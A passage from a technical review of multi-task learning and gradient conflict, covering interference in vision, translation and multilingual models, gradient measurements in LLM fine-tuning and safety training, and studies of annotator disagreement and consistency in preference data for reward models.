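In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020), Standley, Zamir and colleagues used about four million images from 3D scans of buildings. Their five tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating surface orientation, finding distinctive points (keypoints) and finding edges. They trained a network on every combination of these tasks, then repeated the experiment with a larger network and again with only 5% of the data.

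Whether joint training hurt depended partly on the baseline. In the small network, learning all five tasks together gave a total loss 19% worse than using five separate networks of the same size, which together needed five times as much computation. Compared with five networks that each used a fifth of the joint network's computation, the joint network was 0.3% better.

The baseline for pairs of tasks was a single-task network of half the size. Each of the five tasks had four possible partners, which gives 20 results per setting. The table summarizes these results. Positive numbers mean that joint training helped.

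| Setting | Average change | Median change | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data | −1.2% | +1.4% | 11 of 20 |
| Large network, all data | +13.5% | +1.5% | 12 of 20 |
| Large network, 5% of data | +2.6% | −3.2% | 8 of 20 |

Standley and colleagues conclude that tasks are much more likely to benefit from joint training in the larger network, but the medians and counts don't support this. A few very large gains raised the average, while the typical result hardly changed. For example, training with surface orientation improved keypoint detection by 89% in the large network and by 1% in the small one. With less data, it made keypoint detection 1% worse. The last row of the table also goes against the common assumption that joint training helps most when data are scarce, although 5% of this dataset is still 200,000 images.

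Similarity was a poor guide to which tasks to combine. Depth and surface orientation both describe 3D shape, and earlier research had found that a network trained on one adapts easily to the other. When the small network learned them together, it did 0.5% worse on them on average. Across all pairs, ease of adaptation didn't predict the benefit of joint training in any setting, and the results in the small network didn't predict those in the large one (correlation 0.08). In a second set of tasks, however, four that all concerned 3D shape mostly helped one another.

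The benefit was also often one-sided. Training with the surface orientation task improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, but performance on surface orientation itself usually got worse. Two annotators could also gain very different amounts from sharing a model, so a developer might have to test each pair, which would mean 3,321 pairs for the 82 annotators of GoEmotions. The experiments used equal loss weights and did not search over training settings, so better tuning might have changed some of the results.

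### Too few shared features, and too many

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* uses linear regression to explain why a shared network can be too large as well as too small. Task $i$ has inputs $X_i$ and target values $y_i$. A shared matrix $B$ turns each input into $r$ features, and a vector $A_i$ holds the weights that task $i$ gives them. Training on $k$ tasks minimizes

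$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert X_i B A_i - y_i\rVert^2.$$

Let $\theta_i$ be the weights that task $i$ would learn alone. If $r$ is at least $k$, the columns of $B$ can include all of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, and each $A_i$ can select $\theta_i$. Each task then gets the same result as it would alone, so sharing neither hurts nor helps.

This is a drawback when each task has little data. Suppose Sara and Mia both rate responses by brevity alone, so the correct weights for brevity and friendliness are $(1, 0)$. Each has rated only a few responses, and chance errors make the best fit $(1, 0.4)$ for Sara and $(1, -0.4)$ for Mia. With two shared features, each fit keeps its error. With one shared feature and equally informative data, the errors cancel, so the best direction is $(1, 0)$ and both get the correct weights. The same can happen with David in Mia's place, because his head can reverse the sign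 of the shared feature.

The paper also tested this idea on six text-classification tasks, using an older type of language network called an LSTM. The number of shared features ranged from 5 to 500, and 100 worked best. The drop in performance from 100 to 500 features is more informative than the paper's comparison of 100 with 1,205, the sum of the best sizes for six separate networks. That comparison means little because no shared network in the test had more than 500 features.

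The joint network averaged 85.1% accuracy, and the separate ones averaged 82.6%. The largest gains by far were on two sets of film reviews, which draw on the same collection of sentences, so the training data for one may have included test sentences for the other. On the other four tasks, average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.5%, and accuracy at classifying questions fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, found a different pattern with images. They trained networks of 29,000 to 1.8 million parameters on pairs of datasets, with a separate head for each dataset. They measured interference as the joint network's error rate on images that a single-dataset network classifies correctly, and transfer as its accuracy on images that the single-dataset network gets wrong.

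Larger networks generally had less interference and more transfer. On one dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, joint training lowered accuracy in the smallest network and raised it in the largest. However, two networks trained separately on the same images also make different mistakes, so measured interference and transfer would both be above zero even if the datasets had no effect on each other. Zhang and colleagues also left out wider networks because these overfitted, so their results don't rule out a size beyond which the benefit of sharing disappears.

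### Model size, data and language in translation

Machine translation allows larger experiments because a developer can add languages and vary the data for each one. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models of four sizes, from 11 million to 704 million parameters. Their data paired English with 15 other languages, from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. A marker at the start of each sentence indicated the target language.

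They measured interference for one language as

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{bi}}-L_{\text{multi}}}{L_{\text{bi}}},$$

where $L_{\text{bi}}$ is the test loss of a model trained only on that language and English, and $L_{\text{multi}}$ is the test loss of a model trained on other languages as well. A negative value means that the other languages hurt, and a positive value means that they helped.

To test the effect of language similarity, the researchers trained models to translate English into Spanish and either French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. With 15.2 million examples for each language, the choice of second language made little difference. Similarity mattered somewhat more when Spanish had only 118,000 examples. French then helped more than the other languages if the model was big enough, and Chinese helped less.

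They also split a fixed amount of other data among one, four or 14 languages. More languages helped slightly when there was little Spanish data, but this benefit mostly disappeared with the full Spanish dataset and larger models.

Model size, the amount of Spanish data and its share of the total mattered much more. In one test, 15 million of the 75 million examples were for Spanish. Interference was severe in the models with 11 million and 44 million parameters, but there was none in the model with 176 million. The model with 704 million did clearly better than a Spanish-only model of the same size. When the researchers cut the Spanish data to 3.8 million examples, the largest model's loss improved by more than 10%, even though the other languages had 32 times as much data.

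Whether joint training helps or hurts appears to depend on model size relative to the amount of data. Interference turned into benefit at the same point for the 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million Spanish examples and the 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million. Both have about 12 parameters per Spanish example. A reward model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons has 70,000 parameters per comparison. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a reward model starts from a pretrained language model and must retain much of what that model learned. Still, the gap suggests that a shortage of parameters is rarely the main reason a reward model fails to fit annotators who disagree.

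Shaham and colleagues propose a simple cure for the interference that remains, which is to change how often the model sees each language. If language $i$ has $D_i$ examples, the probability of drawing an example from it is

$$P_i \propto D_i^{1/T}.$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, each language appears in proportion to its data. Higher temperatures move the languages towards equal shares. If Sara labelled 800 comparisons and David 200, David's share would be 20% at $T=1$, 33% at $T=2$ and 43% at $T=5$.

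In the two smaller translation models, raising the temperature mostly helped languages with little data and hurt those with a lot. The two larger models did clearly worse at temperatures of 3 and above. Many earlier studies had used a temperature of 5, but 1 or 2 was often better for both groups of languages. Some reports of severe interference may therefore be due to a poor choice of temperature.

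### A loss law for the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much larger a language model must be to learn more languages equally well. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares, along with models of one or two languages for comparison. They then fitted the loss on each language with the formula

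$$L = L_\infty + K^{\phi}\,A\,N^{-\alpha} + K^{\psi}\,B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text in the language concerned. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

The fitted exponents were $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. If the number of languages doubles while the model and the text per language stay the same, the second term grows by a factor of $2^{0.11}$, or about 8%. The third term shrinks by about 3%, because the model also learns something about each language from text in the others.

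To keep the second term constant when the number of languages doubles, the new model size $N'$ must satisfy

$$\frac{(2K)^{\phi}}{(N')^{\alpha}} = \frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N'}{N} = 2^{\phi/\alpha}.$$

Longpre and colleagues calculate that quadrupling the number of languages requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each doubling therefore requires $\sqrt{1.4} \approx 1.18$ times as many parameters and $\sqrt{2.74} \approx 1.66$ times as much text, so the amount of text per language falls by 17%. Going from 4 languages to 50 would take a model about 1.8 times as large, whereas training a separate model for each language would take 12.5 times as many parameters.

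Unlike Shaham and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found that similarity strongly predicts which languages help each other. They scored each pair of languages by how quickly a model trained on both reached the loss of a model trained on only one. A score of zero means neither help nor harm. Pairs that share a writing system had a mean score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Shaham and colleagues compared final losses in translation for two main languages, while Longpre and colleagues compared learning speed in general language modelling and estimated most of their scores from other training runs. Both found that interference shrinks as models grow. Longpre and colleagues also found that, across all language pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the other helped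 it.

### Separating only the layers that conflict

A developer can also add capacity only in the layers where tasks seem to conflict most. During the first quarter of a training run, *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts how often the task gradients for each shared layer have a cosine below a chosen threshold. It then gives each task its own copy of the layers with the highest counts and trains the modified network from scratch.

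Recon changes the network because existing gradient-conflict methods barely reduced how often conflicts occurred. In a test on images that combine a handwritten digit with an item of clothing, the two tasks' gradients had a cosine below −0.01 about 12.6% of the time under plain joint training. PCGrad reduced that share by 4%, GradDrop by 7% and MGDA by 8%, while CAGrad left it unchanged. Recon reduced it by 70%.

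The other methods are designed to correct each step, not to make the tasks agree later, so this result doesn't mean they failed. The conflicts were also mild, with only about 1% of the cosines below −0.03, so PCGrad had little to correct. Recon mostly moved negative cosines closer to zero, since the share below zero fell only from about 44% to 41%.

Its effect on results was clearer. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better. The third column gives the best result among MGDA, PCGrad, GradDrop and CAGrad, where Shi and colleagues tested them.

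| Dataset | Plain joint training | Best gradient-conflict method | Plain training with Recon | Parameters added by Recon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | −0.9% | −0.9% | −0.3% | 1.4% |
| CelebA | +0.6% | +0.8% | +1.9% | 57% |
| CityScapes | −79.3% | −16.2% | −12.6% | 14% |
| NYUv2 | +0.8% | +3.7% | +4.1% | 0.5% |
| PASCAL-Context | −4.8% | −4.4% | −0.7% | 27% |

Plain joint training with Recon beat the best gradient-conflict method on all five datasets. The extreme figures for CityScapes come mostly from one measure, relative depth error, which was 116 with plain joint training, 43 with Recon and 30 with separate networks. Shi and colleagues didn't compare Recon with tuned fixed weights, which turned a loss into a gain on CityScapes in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

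The choice of layers mattered. Giving the tasks their own copies of randomly chosen layers produced larger networks with lower accuracy than copying the layers Recon picked. But for a given network design, Recon picked much the same layers on different datasets, so where conflicts occur may depend more on the design than on what the tasks disagree about.

Recon adds more parameters as the number of tasks grows. On CelebA, it separated only 1.5% of the shared parameters, but giving each of the 40 tasks its own copy required 39 extra copies, which explains the 57% increase in network size. Separating the same layers for 82 annotators would more than double the size of the network.

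Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, trained small language models on English and one of six other languages. They tested how well the models found names of people, places and organizations, scored out of 100. Models trained on a single language averaged 86.9 in that language, and the bilingual models averaged 84.7. Giving each language its own feedforward layers, which process each word's representation separately, raised the bilingual average to 86.5. However, separate layers can also block useful transfer.

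The researchers then trained the models to find names in English only and tested them in the other language. The ordinary bilingual models scored 57.4, but those with separate feedforward layers scored 13.8. Something similar could happen if Sara labelled medical answers and David didn't. Layers trained only on David's labels would learn nothing directly from her judgments of those answers.

This trade-off can be avoided. Wang and colleagues also added small language-specific modules and trained them so that each update to the shared layers would help all languages. These models scored 86.1 within a language and 61.5 across languages, better than the ordinary bilingual models on both tests.

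Their results also bear on whether sharing helps people who have labelled few examples. Joint training with English lowered the French score from 88.0 to 86.5 with the full French dataset, but raised it from 81.7 to 83.2 with only 100,000 French sentences. Standley and colleagues found the opposite when they reduced their image data, so scarce data alone doesn't determine whether joint training helps.

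### Contradictory labels on the same input

In all these experiments, the network had information about which task it was doing. The image networks had a separate output for each task, and the language of a text is usually obvious from the text itself. The translation models relied on the marker that named the target language. Without it, the same English sentence could have conflicting labels, because its correct translation is different in French, Spanish and Chinese.

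Suppose a developer removed the language marker and trained on 15 equally common target languages. The best prediction for an unfamiliar English sentence would give each language a probability of 1/15. Not knowing the target language would add $\log 15 \approx 2.7$ nats to the loss for each sentence, however large the model was. Restoring the marker would remove this extra loss without making the model larger.

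Pooled training on human feedback lacks such a marker. In terms of the *ATLAS* formula, disagreement between unidentified annotators raises $L_\infty$, the part of the loss that neither more parameters nor more data can reduce. The finding that doubling the number of languages requires a model only 1.18 times as large gives no information about this part of the loss.

Sampling temperature can't remove the contradiction either. In translation, showing the model more Romanian changes how well it learns Romanian, but not which translations are correct. With one shared score, the temperature changes what the model learns to predict. Suppose Sara's 800 labels and David's 200 all concern pairs like the two answers about sleep, and Sara always picks the short answer and David the long one. The model would learn that the short answer wins 80% of the time at $T=1$, 67% at $T=2$ and 57% at $T=5$. A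 larger model could only match those percentages more precisely.

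## Measurements: how often gradients conflict in large language models

When two people label the same comparison differently and the model has a single shared score, the gradients from their labels point in exactly opposite directions. We can't infer from this how often gradients conflict in real training, where most examples in a batch are unrelated. Researchers have measured gradients at several stages of training large language models, and their findings differ on how common conflict is.

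### Pretraining

*PiKE* compared the gradients of different data sources in two pretraining runs. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on text in six languages, and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine similarity between gradients from different languages rarely fell below −0.1 and was higher for related languages such as English and German. Between the English sources, it was mostly positive. PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing, since it changes gradients only when they conflict.

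The cosines started high and fell during training. That alone doesn't mean sharing had begun to hurt, since gradients also oppose each other at a good compromise.

Pretraining data also contains little of the contradiction found in human feedback, because an English sentence and a Hindi sentence are not conflicting answers to the same question.

### Preference data

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, studied a case closer to that of Sara and David. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For each of these four values, they took 128 comparisons and computed the gradient that makes the better response more likely, using the attention layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The cosines between the gradients were positive for all six pairs of values, ranging from 0.39 to 0.61.

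At least one of the four gradients had a different sign from the others on about 71% of the parameters. This doesn't necessarily mean that conflict is widespread, because four random signs would differ 87.5% of the time. The figure would still be 60% if the entries followed a normal distribution and every pair of gradients had a cosine of 0.5. Kim and Lee also say that the sign differences don't prove conflict, since a small step along the summed gradient would improve all four values.

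The way they selected data made agreement likely. They assigned each comparison only to the value whose ratings most strongly favoured the response that was better overall. So no comparison appeared twice with opposite winners, as one would if Sara and David disagreed about it.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared whole parameter updates for two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and also found moderate positive cosines.

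Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the same two objectives without measuring gradients. They trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, and looked for neurons that were especially active on each objective. Nearly half of these neurons were the same for both. Copying their activity into the mixed model pushed it in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from the helpful-only or the harmless-only model. They conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons.

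However, the mixed models were only slightly less helpful, averaging 50.3% accuracy across 17 helpfulness tests, compared with 51.3% for the helpful-only models. Sharing neurons also isn't necessarily harmful. The two objectives could use one feature, such as willingness to answer, in opposite ways if the prompt shows which objective applies, as in the example of Sara and David's views on length.

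### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the better answers the model generates. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, 2026) compared the two methods on math, science, logic and code, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They trained on the four domains either mixed together or one after another. The table gives accuracy on a test for each domain.

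| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Supervised training lowered accuracy only when it was done in stages. In another experiment, which updated all the model's parameters, mixed supervised training raised the average over six benchmarks by 5.2 points, compared with 5.5 for training a separate model for each domain. The "conflict" in the paper's title is therefore mostly the forgetting of earlier stages. Pooled reward-model training mixes everyone's comparisons, so the results for mixed training are more relevant to it.

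To explain the difference, the researchers trained on each domain separately and compared the total parameter change from each run. After supervised training, the cosines between domains were mostly between 0.1 and 1, although a few updates, such as those for math and code, pointed in opposite directions. After reinforcement learning, the cosines averaged about 0.00001. The supervised changes were also about 250 times as long.

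These cosines didn't predict how training on one domain affected the others. In supervised training, the updates mostly overlapped, yet training on one domain lowered accuracy on the rest by 5.1 points on average. Training on math alone with reinforcement learning raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, even though the updates from different domains were almost perpendicular.

Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so a cosine of 0.00001 is no different from chance. To interpret this result, we would need the cosine between two runs on the same domain with different random seeds. If that were also close to zero, we could learn little about the domains from the small cosines between them.

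Zhu, Jin and colleagues attribute the small cosines to the way their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, scores answers. The model generates $G$ answers to each question. The advantage $A_k$ of answer $k$ is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages always add up to zero. Let $S_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $k$, and $\bar S$ the average of these gradients. Then

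$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k\,(S_k-\bar S).$$

In reinforcement learning, whatever the gradients of all the answers have in common cancels out, which doesn't happen in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers prove that the expected dot product between two tasks' gradients is at most the product of two typical lengths, one per task. For supervised fine-tuning, these are the lengths of the full gradients, which they measured at about 7.1. For reinforcement learning, they are the lengths of the differences $S_k-\bar S$, about 0.01.

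This limits the dot product but not the cosine. If both gradients were 100 times shorter, their dot product would be 10,000 times smaller, but their cosine would stay the same. The argument that the gradients are nearly perpendicular also depends on the assumption that the differences $S_k-\bar S$ are independent across tasks and average to zero.

The assumption fails when two people judge the same answers. Suppose the model generates the short and the long answer about sleep. Sara's reward is 1 for the short one and 0 for the long one, and David's is the reverse. Sara's advantages are then 1 and −1 and David's are −1 and 1, so their gradients are exactly opposed even though each person's advantages add up to zero.

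### Conflict in parts of the network

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured gradient conflict in reinforcement learning on a mix of math problems, which have a correct answer, and general chat, which a reward model scores. The math and chat gradients often conflicted, with a negative cosine between them. The cosine varied between training steps and between modules, such as the attention blocks in different layers.

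A cosine for the whole network can hide such variation. If $g_i^m$ is the part of task $i$'s gradient that belongs to module $m$, then

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\sum_m \frac{\lVert g_i^m\rVert\,\lVert g_j^m\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\,\cos(g_i^m,g_j^m).$$

If a network has two modules with equally long gradients, and two tasks' gradients have a cosine of +0.6 in one module and −0.4 in the other, their cosine over the whole network is +0.1. Ordinary PCGrad would leave the gradients unchanged, although the tasks conflict in one of the two modules. The researchers therefore applied PCGrad to each module separately. The table gives average scores on tests of math, chat, instruction following and general knowledge.

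| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | PCGrad, whole gradient | PCGrad, each module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, math and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with instruction following added | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction following added | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, ordinary PCGrad accounted for most of the gain. Working module by module made a clearer difference with three.

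Cai, Liang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning in stages causes forgetting. Training Qwen on math after chat lowered its average chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. Zhu, Jin and colleagues saw steady gains instead, possibly because their four domains all involve reasoning towards a correct answer and chat depends more on style. Math training also tended to make the model's output less varied, while chat training made it more varied.

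In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared safety gradients with general-knowledge gradients in even smaller parts of the model, the attention heads, which select which earlier words the model uses. (These heads are unrelated to the output heads for Sara and David.) For each head, they multiplied a measure of conflict by a measure of how much the model's general ability depends on that head.

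After safety training that updated only the quarter of heads with the highest scores, Qwen's accuracy on general tests was 54.8%. When training updated only the quarter with the lowest scores, accuracy was 73.3% and safety was slightly better. The score combines conflict with importance, so we can't attribute the whole difference to conflict.

### Safety training and harmful data

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a case closer to contradictory labels. A customer fine-tunes a language model on their own data, some of which pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. The company hosting the model adds safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. As the harmful share of the customer's data rose, the cosine between the gradients from the two datasets fell.

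| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Even when all the customer's data taught the opposite of the safety data, the cosine between their gradients was far from −1. But small cosines accompanied large changes in behaviour. When the two datasets were simply mixed, 3.1% of responses were unsafe if 5% of the customer's data was harmful, and 37.5% were unsafe if 25% was.

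A weak conflict can have a large effect if it always points the same way. Suppose each training step has length 1, with a component of 0.05 against safety and the rest in a random direction. After 1,000 steps, about as many as in these experiments, the components against safety add up to 50. The random parts partly cancel and typically add up to about 32.

SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, as PCGrad would, but leaves the safety gradient unchanged. It kept unsafe responses at 4.2% when 25% of the data was harmful. But SafeGrad also replaced the usual safety loss with one that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, so this result may not be due to the projection alone.

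### Noise and gradient length

Sampling noise also pulls cosines from small batches towards zero, as it did when Sara and David labelled different comparisons. Let $k$ be the ratio of noise to true gradient, in squared length, for a single example. Averaging over $n$ examples divides the squared length of the noise by $n$, so the measured cosine between two tasks is approximately

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \frac{n}{n+k}\times \text{true cosine}.$$

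*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of $k$. Across 100 tasks with images and text, gradients from 200 examples had an average cosine of 0.847 with gradients from 1,000 examples. If the 200 were among the 1,000, $k$ is about 109. A true cosine of −0.5 would then appear as −0.04 with 10 examples per task, −0.11 with 32, −0.27 with 128 and −0.45 with 1,000. Averaging the measured cosine over many small batches wouldn't correct this, because each measurement is biased toward zero. The value of $k$ varies with the data and is probably much smaller for refusals that resemble one another.

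Reinforcement learning adds noise because the model samples its own answers. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated the cosines between the gradients of training problems and a validation set twice, with different random seeds. The correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.30 with 32 sampled answers per problem and 0.79 with 512. Cai, Liang and colleagues trained with eight answers per prompt, so some of the variation they saw between steps may be noise.

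Noise also makes it hard to interpret the share of training steps on which gradients conflict. *CORD* (2026) trained a model to shop on a simulated website with two objectives, reinforcement learning and distillation (imitating another model). The cosine between their gradients was negative in 48.2% of 2,741 minibatch measurements, close to the roughly 50% that two unrelated objectives would produce.

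A cosine also leaves out the lengths of the gradients. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) calculates how GRPO treats groups of users who approve of different shares of a model's answers. If a group approves of a share $\rho$, the average size of its advantages is $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. This is 1.0 for a group that approves of half the answers and 0.6 for one that approves of 10% or 90%. The first group therefore influences training more, whatever the angle between the gradients.

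### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured gradients separately for individual annotators or demographic groups in a large language model. The four values in UltraFeedback are the closest substitute, but they are different criteria applied by one AI rater.

Researchers could conveniently start with the classifier that Davani and colleagues built, which has one head per annotator. In the Gab Hate Corpus, each of the 18 annotators labelled about 4,600 posts on average. If posts were assigned at random, any two annotators would have about 540 in common. Researchers could compute each annotator's gradient on the shared encoder, layer by layer and at several points in training. They could estimate the noise from the cosine between gradients computed on two random halves of one annotator's labels, then correct for it with the formula above.

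Researchers would need to analyze the posts that two annotators share separately from the rest. On shared posts, the cosine between the annotators' gradients partly reflects how often they gave the same label. On the other posts, the cosine would indicate whether their differences extend to new material. Repeating the measurement with one output for everyone would help separate contradiction from competition for features. If two people's gradients conflict when they share an output but agree when they have separate heads, the two people probably rely on the same features and draw opposite conclusions from them.

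To find out whether sharing a model leaves either person worse off, the researchers would have to train it with and without the other person's labels.

The same measurement would be harder for reward models if each person labels few comparisons. With 50 comparisons each and $k=109$, a true cosine of −0.5 between two people would appear as −0.16. Grouping people by demographic would provide more data per gradient, but averaging over a group would hide disagreements among its members.

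## Annotation studies: what disagreement consists of

Treating annotators as tasks makes sense only if each person's labels follow a lasting pattern. If Sara always picks the short answer and David the long one, a model can learn what each of them wants. But if an annotator would choose differently when asked again next week, parameters specific to that annotator would mostly fit noise.

### What people disagree about

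*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the individual labels in two datasets whose earlier public versions gave only one combined label per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by four people who mark one response as slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons. Three to five people score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores is used as the preference.

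"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines preferences as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. This applies to 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The paper examines 100 such comparisons from each dataset and identifies ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. One comparison can have several causes.

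| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
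| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken responses | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so Sara and David's dispute is typical. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals matter more there.

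Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and responses. If people disagree about two responses of very different lengths, length is a likely reason, but that doesn't show that any of them would make the same choice again. Assigning the categories also requires judgment. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

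### Reward models on divided comparisons

The same researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one version on the majority label for each comparison and another on every individual label. The table shows the models' average confidence in the response they scored higher on new MultiPref comparisons.

| Annotators' judgments | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
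|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most people call a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Preferences diverge | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% |

Both models were about as confident when people were divided as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen comparison that divided people as closer than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would give 50%, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49% on the two datasets.

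In theory, pooled training on all labels teaches a model what share of people prefer each response, but only for comparisons the model has fitted, and the comparisons here were new. A model that gives each response a single score can represent a split only by scoring both responses similarly, and these models did so more for ties than for real disputes. Models that also predicted how much people's ratings of a response would vary did better, at 58% to 65%. They learned from ties and degrees of preference as well as from which response won.

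### Do people agree with themselves?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own preference judgments. People compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, only one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% if they had first called it much better and 59% if slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

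A rate of 68% can occur with a stable preference. Suppose someone picks the short answer with probability $q$ each time. Two independent choices match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 0.68 when $q=0.8$. This person clearly prefers short answers, but a single label is a noisy measure of that preference because it has a 20% chance of favouring the other answer.

People also change their answers when they repeat other kinds of annotation. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

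In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in existing data with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points. These figures don't necessarily mean that comparisons between responses are unreliable, since a person can score both responses lower on a second day and still prefer the same one.

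One PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Of 44 exact repeats with large rating differences, the researchers classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't describe annotations in general.

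### What identity and demographics predict

People can be inconsistent on single items and still differ from one another in stable ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could recognize annotators. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision. The researchers gave the classifier a numerical representation of each label and explanation, after removing much of the sentence pair's content from that representation.

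The classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Averaging cancels what is specific to each sentence pair and keeps the person's habits.

Some of those habits concern writing, though. Features of the explanations, such as length and wording, were enough to identify the annotator 50% of the time, but ordinary preference labels come without explanations. The four people also differed in how often they used each label, which is closer to a difference in judgment. But recognizing a person is easier than predicting their next choice. In Eldagla and colleagues' study, for example, personal weights didn't improve predictions for the real people.

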